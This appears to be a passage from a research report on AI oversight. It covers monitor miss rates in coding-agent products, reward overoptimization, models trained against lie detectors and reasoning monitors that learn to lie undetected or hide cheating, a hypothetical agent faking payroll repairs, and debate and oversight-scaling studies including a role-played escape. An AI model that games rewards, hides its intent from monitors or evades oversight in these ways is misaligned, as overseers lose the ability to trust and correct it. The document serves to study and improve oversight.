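| Overseer | Test material | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Clearly dangerous commands, also shown to people | 11% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% |
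| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic attacks through instructions planted in files or web pages | 0.7% |

The dangerous commands come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for auto mode. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline is what you would expect from people who approve nearly everything.

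Both systems send a refusal back to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually tries something else. Most of the 5,000 false alarms in the example of a million actions would therefore lead to a retry instead of taking five minutes of a reviewer's time. But retries also give a persistent agent more chances. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43 per cent of the time. Both companies therefore stop the agent after repeated refusals, which in Claude Code means three in a row or twenty in a session.

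Neither system would have stopped the fake payroll repair. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project without the overseer checking the edits, and Auto-review covers only actions outside the sandbox. These overseers look for damage the user didn't authorise, and they also block honest mistakes, so their standard differs from acceptability. An automatic code reviewer would be more likely to catch the three hard-coded salaries. OpenAI runs one on every internal pull request and has set it to raise few false alarms, so it will miss some faults.

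OpenAI also has a model review its internal coding agents' actions afterward. According to IT Brief Australia, this system covered tens of millions of runs in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. It flagged everything that employees had reported, but that doesn't show how often both the employees and the overseer missed a problem. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that strategically hides its intent, since such a model could make a harmful request look routine.

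### Adding the score to the training loss

To train on the score, a developer adds a term to the ordinary loss:

*L* = −P_overseer(*A*(*M*)),

where P_overseer(*A*(*M*)) is the probability the overseer gives that model *M* is acceptable. Raising that probability from 0.12 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.78. The formula contains only the overseer's estimate, so training gets the same benefit whether the model has stopped doing the unacceptable thing or has hidden it.

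Suppose the payroll agent's reward is 1 for passing the tests, plus the overseer's score. If the agent fakes a repair and admits it in its reasoning, the overseer scores it 0.12, so the reward is 1.12. Honest work passes the tests on only 60 per cent of hard repairs but scores 0.95, so its average reward is 1.55. A well-hidden fake that the overseer scores at 0.9 gets 1.9.

An agent that starts out faking repairs openly therefore gains reward by becoming honest, but would gain more by hiding the fakes. What it learns depends partly on whether it ever tries a hidden fake during training. It also depends on the overseer, because honest work earns more reward if the overseer scores hidden fakes below 0.55.

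*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* predicts that almost any safe system will include a term for acceptability in its training loss, but argues that this isn't enough. The term rewards acceptable behaviour on average, and only on inputs like those in training. A model that plans may also acquire a goal that differs from the loss but produces the same behaviour during training.

### How a reward stops measuring what it should

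*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already studied a similar problem in reward models that score the quality of answers. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured the true reward with the gold model.

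At first both rewards rose. Later the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which says how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. With *d* as its square root, the true reward closely followed

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

when they picked the proxy's favourite among *n* answers, and

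*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

when they used reinforcement learning. The constant *a* describes the early gain and *b* describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading.

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2 in the first formula, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5 and falls back to zero when *d* is 5. Picking the highest-scoring of *n* answers gives a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers than that would raise the score but make the chosen answer worse.

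Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in true reward to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then reward answers that are far too long. Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the true reward and the errors are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, half of every apparent gain is real, so the true reward keeps rising.

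Larger proxies and more labels gave better results. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not overoptimise more. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that none of their models could manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

Some methods train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in these methods. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted here too.

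Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can usefully optimise with a given amount of data. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards and *p* is the share of all responses that could answer a given request. Once *K* passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm if *p* is not too small, so a thousand times as much labelling raises the possible gain by only about 41 per cent. The predicted effect of more data closely matched experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, though these also used a gold reward model instead of people. An overseer's ability to withstand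 training would therefore improve only slowly as labels are added.

Rubrics don't prevent the problem either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on rubric scores for medical answers. Its true score on a different, harder set of questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while its rubric score kept rising to 72 per cent. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points over training as its measured reward rose. Of 320 test questions, it went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on four. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

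### Training on the written reasoning

The experiment closest to Lanham's proposal is by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. Their overseer caught far more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning. When they also made the overseer's judgement part of the reward, penalising reasoning that showed a plan to cheat, the agent's reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the overseer. Lanham had warned about this effect, called obfuscation, in 2022. After such training, reasoning that shows no plan to cheat is much weaker evidence that the agent isn't cheating.

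Rewarding authentic reasoning directly has also proved difficult. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a reward based on how much a model's decisions changed when researchers altered its reasoning. The reward didn't make the reasoning more faithful. One explanation is that a model could earn it by making its decisions depend on whether the reasoning contained some text, whatever the text said.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a partial success with models that answer questions about images. The researchers rewarded the models only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it. This helped keep the reasoning and answers consistent, but the models fell back on easy strategies, such as following correct hints the researchers had added, and didn't learn to tell good hints from bad ones.

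### When a lie detector in training produces honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when training against an overseer works. They built about 65,000 examples in which a model knows some facts and someone asks about them, each with a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

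The researchers used 5 per cent of the examples to train a lie detector, a probe on a model's activations. Simulated raters then compared the answers in the remaining examples. They valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, so they chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on these choices.

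With reinforcement learning, the result depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught. If it caught less than about 70 per cent, the trained model lied in most of its answers, often more than 85 per cent of them. One model lied 93 per cent of the time after training with a detector that caught 57 per cent of lies, and another lied 8 per cent of the time after training with one that caught 95 per cent.

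The rewards alone don't explain why lying remained advantageous for so long. If a detector catches a share *t* of lies at random, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*, which exceeds the reward for telling the truth only when *t* is below a third. The models lied even when the detector caught well over half the lies in the original data, so they must have learned which lies it missed. The detector read the original model's activations, not the trained model's, so the trained model could evade it only by changing what it wrote.

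The training method also mattered. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, so it can stumble on a lie that works and repeat it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model explores much less. With detectors of realistic accuracy, DPO kept the rate of lying below 25 per cent.

Keeping the trained model close to an honest starting point also reduced lying. With a detector that caught about 68 per cent of lies, a strong penalty on KL divergence brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to an undetected-lie rate of about 90 per cent. Gao found that the penalty works like early stopping, which can still help if the model starts out honest and hasn't yet learned to evade the detector.

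These results also affect which threshold a developer should choose. The detector caught about 68 per cent of lies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and about 91 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. When blocking actions, a firm might choose the first setting so that its reviewers have fewer false alarms to check. In training, that setting could teach an honest model to lie, so the extra false alarms from the second are probably worth accepting.

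Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and fairly small models whose developer had already trained them to be honest, so the 70 and 90 per cent figures won't carry over exactly to other systems. Lies may be easier to detect in the activations of larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. When Cundy and Gleave trained with a more accurate reward model, the resulting model generally lied more.

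### Paying a model to fool its overseer

If a model doesn't exploit its overseer during training, the overseer may be robust, or the model may just not have found the weakness. An experiment with the word game Codenames tried to separate these by rewarding the model for exploiting the overseer. The model gives a one-word clue, and its partner tries to guess the good words without picking a bad one. A fixed program played the partner, so the researchers could compute how good every clue really was. They gave the overseer a known flaw, such as ignoring one of the four bad words, and rewarded the model with

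*R* = *Rₒ* + *k*(*Rₒ* − *Rᵣ*).

Here *Rₒ* is the flawed overseer's score, *Rᵣ* is the score a flawless overseer would give, and *k* sets how much reward the model gets for widening the gap between them.

With no bonus for widening the gap, the true score tended to level off while the flawed overseer's score kept rising. With *k* at 0.375, the true score ended about 0.65 words lower than without the bonus, while the overseer's score fell by only about 0.05. The drop in the true score was substantial, since a model trained with a flawless overseer scored about 3.3 words.

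The researchers then made the model list the words it was aiming for, so that the overseer had to check only those. The true score now fell less, by about 0.3 words, even with a worse flaw and twice the bonus. The overseer's score again fell by about 0.05. This suggests that a developer can make an overseer harder to exploit by changing what it has to check, without making it more capable.

The test needs a flawless overseer for comparison, so a developer can run it only on tasks where the right answer is known. It also used a small model and a simple game. Still, it gives stronger evidence than an ordinary training run in which nobody notices cheating.

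### Should developers train against the overseer?

Hubinger accepted that training on the check might teach a model to pass it, but he expected only ordinary, solvable overfitting while the model is still honest. The experiments suggest that overfitting alone can do a lot of damage. Gao's models couldn't deliberately manipulate anyone, and the lying models in Cundy and Gleave's study didn't need a lasting goal to learn which lies went undetected. Hubinger may well be right that overfitting is solvable, since accurate detectors did produce mostly honest models. But none of these experiments trained a model on a precursor such as myopia, as he proposed. They also didn't test whether the penalty would keep a model away from deception throughout training, which his buffer and oversight gradient conditions require.

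Other researchers would keep some overseers out of training and use them only for audits, so that training doesn't directly teach the model to fool them. One reader of Steinhardt's proposal for specialised overseers saw the appeal of this but thought it would make the overseers considerably less useful, because an audit can find a fault without correcting it.

An audit can still improve what a developer releases. Suppose half of all training runs produce a deceptive model, and an audit catches 90 per cent of those and passes every honest one. About 9 per cent of the models that pass will be deceptive (0.05/0.55). If the developer discards each model that fails and starts an independent run, that figure stays the same however many attempts it takes. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until a model passes, the audit gradually becomes part of the training, and a pass becomes weaker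 evidence that the model is honest.

Developers can also use what an overseer finds to improve the training tasks. If the overseer finds that the payroll agent fakes repairs when the tests cover only three salaries, the developer can add tests with a thousand randomly chosen salaries. The agent is then rewarded neither for faking repairs nor for looking honest. This works only for faults that someone can fix by improving the task, which is easier for payroll code than for pension advice.

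The experiments support limited training against an overseer that catches nearly all violations, with a strong penalty for moving away from a model the developer already trusts. They support penalising suspicious reasoning much less, because that can remove the evidence without stopping the behaviour. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a separate overseer out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first. This is especially important for very large models. The researchers in these experiments could see the true reward fall because they had a gold model, an answer key or a flawless overseer for comparison. A developer has none of these when people can't check the model's work.

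## How well AI overseers judge, with and without people

A developer who can't check a very large model's work can give people an AI assistant to help check it, or let an AI overseer judge it alone. Researchers have tested both, mostly on questions with known answers, so they could count how often the judge was right.

### Critics that point out flaws

At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of Leike's argument that an assistant's help is easier to evaluate than the work itself. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they trained a language model to write critiques that each point out a flaw in a summary. They then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of stories and articles. In half the cases, people also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could use, edit or ignore.

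People with critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws and took only slightly longer. Some of the extra objections might have been false, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries with a planted flaw. Readers found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with critiques and 27 per cent without. The writers judged 71 per cent of the objections valid when readers had critiques and 73 per cent when they didn't, so critiques had not made readers much more likely to raise false objections.

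The model sometimes recognised a bad summary but couldn't explain what was wrong with it, and this gap didn't clearly narrow in larger models. An overseer with the same weakness might correctly give the fake payroll repair an acceptability score of 0.12 but not give the programmer a reason they could check.

Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic for code described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). For most of its training examples, contractors took programs written by ChatGPT, inserted subtle bugs and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model and then the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.

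The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data. These contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. For mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63 per cent of the time. The researchers thought that some programmers could surely beat CriticGPT, but those programmers don't write most of the labels.

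The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, the edited versions were more thorough than what the contractors wrote unaided and contained fewer false or trivial complaints than the critic's originals. These human-AI teams didn't find more real problems than the critic alone, so the people contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

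A developer can also trade missed bugs against false alarms without involving people. CriticGPT generated 28 candidate critiques, and a program picked the one with the highest

*r* + λ*k*,

where *r* is the reward model's score, *k* is the number of passages the critique comments on and λ is a setting. Suppose a critique with two comments has *r* = 1.0 and one with five comments has *r* = 0.4. With λ at 0.1 the shorter critique wins, by 1.2 to 0.9. With λ at 0.3 the longer one wins, by 1.9 to 1.6, and it is likelier to contain both the real bug and an imaginary one. Teams of contractors and critics achieved a better balance than the critic managed at any setting the researchers tried.

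McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers that a contractor had already rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24 per cent of cases. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison slightly favours the critic, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, but it had clearly found problems that people had missed.

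These programs were short, and nobody tested whether the critic would notice that renaming a column in the payroll database breaks a pension program in another file.

### Judgement or deference?

In both OpenAI studies, the critic pointed people to something specific. Participants in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) got less structured help. The study used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is better at a task than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then grade the results against answers experts would accept. This puts the participants in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model that outperforms all experts.

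One group answered exam questions from many subjects. The other had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story. Both could chat with an assistant that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote among four people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
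| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The teams scored about ten points or more above either the people or the model alone. But each group had only four people, after the researchers removed one from each who had outscored the model without its help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people needed this kind of feedback to learn to distrust a bad adviser.

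In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these conversations. On the exam questions, people were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. The researchers suggest that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole gain. The exam questions had four options, so someone who scores 57.2 per cent by guessing whenever they don't know must know about 43 per cent of the answers. The model also scored 57.2 per cent when asked directly. If it did equally well on the 57 per cent of questions that the person didn't know, the team would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76 per cent, which is almost exactly what the teams scored. But the model may have done worse on those questions, and then people must have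 contributed something more. The explanation also fits the reading task less well, because people could ask for a quotation and look it up in the story.

Teams that work this way lose their advantage once the person has no knowledge that the model lacks. To test people without that advantage, Recchia and colleagues chose two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told 192 participants that the model was right most of the time, and it was right on 75 per cent of the questions. The participants scored 55 per cent before talking to the model and 71 per cent afterwards, which was lower than if they had accepted every answer it gave.

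Half of the participants also read an argument for each option before the conversation. They were better at rejecting the model's wrong answers, but their overall accuracy was not reliably higher.

In a second study, 106 freelancers saw the model's answer and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a model-written list of questions to check. Those with the list scored 73 per cent, and those without it scored 74 per cent. On average, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and paying for correct answers didn't prevent this. The list may have been a weak aid, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of its questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

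Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer, and they also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored higher than any of the 106 freelancers. The group of ten is tiny, but its results suggest that people could find the answers by searching carefully, and that seeing a confident answer first may have stopped some from finding them. A payroll reviewer could make the same mistake after reading "fixed rounding error" or seeing an overseer's score of 0.95 before reading the code.

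### Giving people the cases the AI finds hard

Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams usually did better than either alone when the people were already better than the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for the cases where people were still better than the AI and gave people only those cases.

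An AI rater searched the web and judged whether each sentence in a set of answers from Gemini, Google's language model, was factually accurate. It ran 50 times on each sentence. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with it. Over 1,918 sentences, the AI rater was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of about five people.

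However, on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while the people were right 71.3 per cent of the time. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, with people rating only about 15 per cent of the sentences. The researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off from results on these same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

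Only one of the nine ways tried to help people with the difficult sentences improved their accuracy significantly. It showed them the search results and quotations that the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, this raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When the verdict was wrong, people did about as well as they did unaided. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 per cent where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate where it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3 per cent accuracy when people saw the quotations alone and several of them voted on each sentence.

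For the payroll agent, this would mean running its function on a fourth salary and showing the reviewer the result without the overseer's score. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people defer less if they have to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's.

With practice, individual raters' accuracy over the whole set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. By then, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the sentences between people and AI still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3 per cent. A developer would have to keep measuring which kind of help works, and for which reviewers.

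### Weak models judging strong ones

An AI overseer that works without people may have to judge a model stronger than itself. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied this with language models in place of human judges. The judges answered two-option questions from nine collections in three ways. In the first, they answered without help. In the second, they questioned a single adviser, usually a stronger model, which had to argue for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. In the third, they read a debate in which two copies of the stronger model argued for opposite answers over three rounds.

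| Task | Debate compared with a single adviser | Debate compared with answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text the judge can't see | More accurate | More accurate, except for the weakest judge |
| Mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge | More accurate | Mixed: little or no gain for mid-strength judges, worse for the weakest and strongest |
| Questions with images | More accurate | No significant difference |

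The single adviser is easy to beat because it argues for a wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicts it. Direct answering is harder to beat. Debate helped most where the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but judges did even better when they read the text themselves. A very large model will probably differ from its overseer in skill as well as access to information. The second row of the table is closer to that situation, and debate helped much less there.

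In real use, an adviser would normally argue for the answer it considers correct. The stronger model picked the right answer in 71 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of task. When it advised alone, judges were about as likely to accept its wrong choices as its right ones. When a copy argued against it, judges rejected far more of its wrong choices and a few more of its right ones.

Overall accuracy can hide the benefit of approving fewer wrong answers. Suppose the adviser is right 84 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 90 per cent of its answers, whether right or wrong. The judge is then right 77.2 per cent of the time and approves a wrong answer in 14.4 per cent of cases. If debate lowers acceptance to 80 per cent for right answers and 50 per cent for wrong ones, accuracy falls to 75.2 per cent, but the judge approves a wrong answer in only 8 per cent of cases. A developer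 who trains a model on the judge's verdicts might well prefer debate, since every approved wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, which is encouraging for debate between very large models. Longer debates made no difference. Letting the judge reason in writing before its verdict either had no effect or lowered accuracy, perhaps because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training on debates would improve judges, since ordinary training mostly teaches models to answer questions directly.

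### How success falls as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly oversight gets harder as the overseen model grows more capable relative to its overseer. Up to 14 language models played four games in which one side tries to deceive or evade the other: a party game with a hidden culprit, a debate, a search for hidden flaws in programs and a role-played escape.

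In each game a model gets two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for its play as overseer and one for its play as the overseen model. If these ratings are *E*ₒ for the overseer and *E*ₘ for its opponent, the overseer's chance of winning is

*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*E*ₘ − *E*ₒ)/400)).

The researchers chose the ratings that best fitted the results of all the matches. An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Its chance falls to 24 per cent if it is rated 200 points lower, and to 9 per cent if it is rated 400 points lower.

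They then compared these game ratings with each model's general ability, measured by a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots. In the debate and the role-played escape, more capable models were better overseers but no harder to oversee. In the programming game, general ability helped the model hiding the flaw much more than the model looking for it. This was because stronger models were more likely to write a flawed program that worked well enough to count, not because they hid flaws more cleverly.

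For an overseen model 400 points above its overseer in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7 per cent in debate, 13.5 per cent in the party game, 10.0 per cent in the programming game and 9.4 per cent in the escape. The debate figure is close to chance. These estimates assume the best number of steps between overseer and overseen model, and they fall further for larger gaps in ability. They are extrapolations, because the general ratings of the models in the study spanned only 274 points.

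### When a chain of overseers helps

A developer could try to close a large gap in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

In one of Engels and colleagues' examples, the overseen model is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability but only 300 points above it in game rating. In either role, each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's game rating. If the two models had the same general ability, the overseen model's game rating would therefore be 200 points below the overseer's (300 − 500), so the overseer has the advantage when both are equally capable.

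In a single step, the overseer is rated 300 points below the target and succeeds 15.1 per cent of the time. A model halfway between them, 250 points above the first overseer in general ability, allows oversight in two steps. As an overseen model, it is rated only 50 points above the first overseer, so the first step succeeds 42.9 per cent of the time. As an overseer, it is rated 250 points above the first, which leaves it 50 points below the target, so the second step also succeeds 42.9 per cent of the time. Both steps succeed 18.4 per cent of the time. With three steps, each succeeds 54.8 per cent of the time, but all three succeed only 16.4 per cent of the time. Two steps are therefore best, but oversight still fails more than 80 per cent of the time.

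With *n* equal steps, a gap of *G* in general ability and a gap of *D* in game rating, the chance of success is

(1 + 10^((*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400))^−*n*.

Adding steps makes *G*/*n* smaller and each step easier, but it also adds chances to fail. The term *D* − *G* is the overseen model's advantage over an equally capable overseer. It stays the same however many steps there are, and a chain can help only if it is negative. If *D* and *G* are both 500, one step succeeds 5.3 per cent of the time and two steps only 3.7 per cent. In some cases Engels and colleagues calculated, where the game strongly favoured the overseer and the gap in general ability was large, a chain raised the chance of success from about 5 to about 95 per cent.

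So before building a chain, a developer should find ways to give the overseer an advantage, as listing the intended words did in the Codenames experiment. A payroll firm could similarly require the agent to explain every fixed number in its code.

### Amplified oversight and errors at the base

Google DeepMind calls this general approach amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, even after those systems surpass people in some fields. According to Jain and colleagues, the company's researchers preferred this name to "scalable oversight", which can also mean checking a very large number of cases. An AI can help a person judge, as the critics do, or the two can divide the cases between them. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan also discusses chains of overseers, which it calls bootstrapping.

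AI judges already beat typical paid raters at checking facts and finding planted bugs, but there are still reasons to keep people involved. Jain and colleagues argue that people and AI judges may have different weaknesses, which would make a team harder to exploit than either alone. What people want also changes, and an AI can't know what they want now without consulting them. An AI rater might also scheme and sabotage the ratings. People might eventually rate few outputs themselves and mostly write the rules, train the AI raters and check their work.

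One objection to such schemes is that they still rest on simple human judgements, and an error in those judgements can pass through every level built on them. Suppose the people who train the first critic see nothing wrong with "updated function to satisfy tests" as a description of hard-coding three salaries. They will treat any objection to that description as trivial and rank it low, so the critic will learn not to object. When that critic then helps people judge a stronger one, neither the people nor the critic will raise the problem.

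Random errors do much less damage than consistent ones. If each of five levels independently lost 2 per cent of the violations that reached it, about 90 per cent would remain after all five. But if the first judges never recognise a certain kind of violation, the levels above may miss all of it, however accurate they are at everything else. McAleese and colleagues accept that critics could remove some human biases but introduce consistent biases of their own.

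A higher level can also correct a lower one. In the physics tests, specialists found errors in their own solutions after a model disagreed with them, and some contractors who read the critic's objection marked down answers that colleagues had called flawless. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to errors that people would still make after someone had pointed them out. Before training anything on less experienced people's rankings, a developer can look for these errors by showing experienced reviewers the exact objection and seeing whether they accept it.

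### Known answers and cooperative models

Nearly all of these studies scored judges against known answers. Measuring accuracy requires this, but oversight matters most where nobody knows the answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it is hard to check whether an oversight method works because people struggle to judge the tasks that need it. Even sandwiching has this problem, since it can show that non-experts working with a model match experts, but not that the same method will work on problems too hard for the experts.

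Few of the overseen models were trying to mislead anyone without being told to. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the researchers told the wrong-side advisers to argue for false answers, but the advisers' developers had trained them to be honest, which may have made them bad at lying. Engels and colleagues also instructed models to deceive. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome a wrong answer from the model and found that many had succeeded by getting it to contradict itself, a clue they would not get from a model that stayed consistent.

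The planted flaws in the two OpenAI studies come closer to deliberate deception, because contractors had tried to make them hard to find. But the contractors had limited time, while a very large model could try many versions of a fake repair and submit the one its overseer was least likely to catch.

Most of the tests also measured whether an answer was correct, not whether a wrong answer was an honest mistake. Researchers could test that directly by collecting pairs of equally wrong repairs, one made in good faith and one faked, from agents whose training had given them a reason to fake. They could then count how often an overseer scores the good-faith repair higher.
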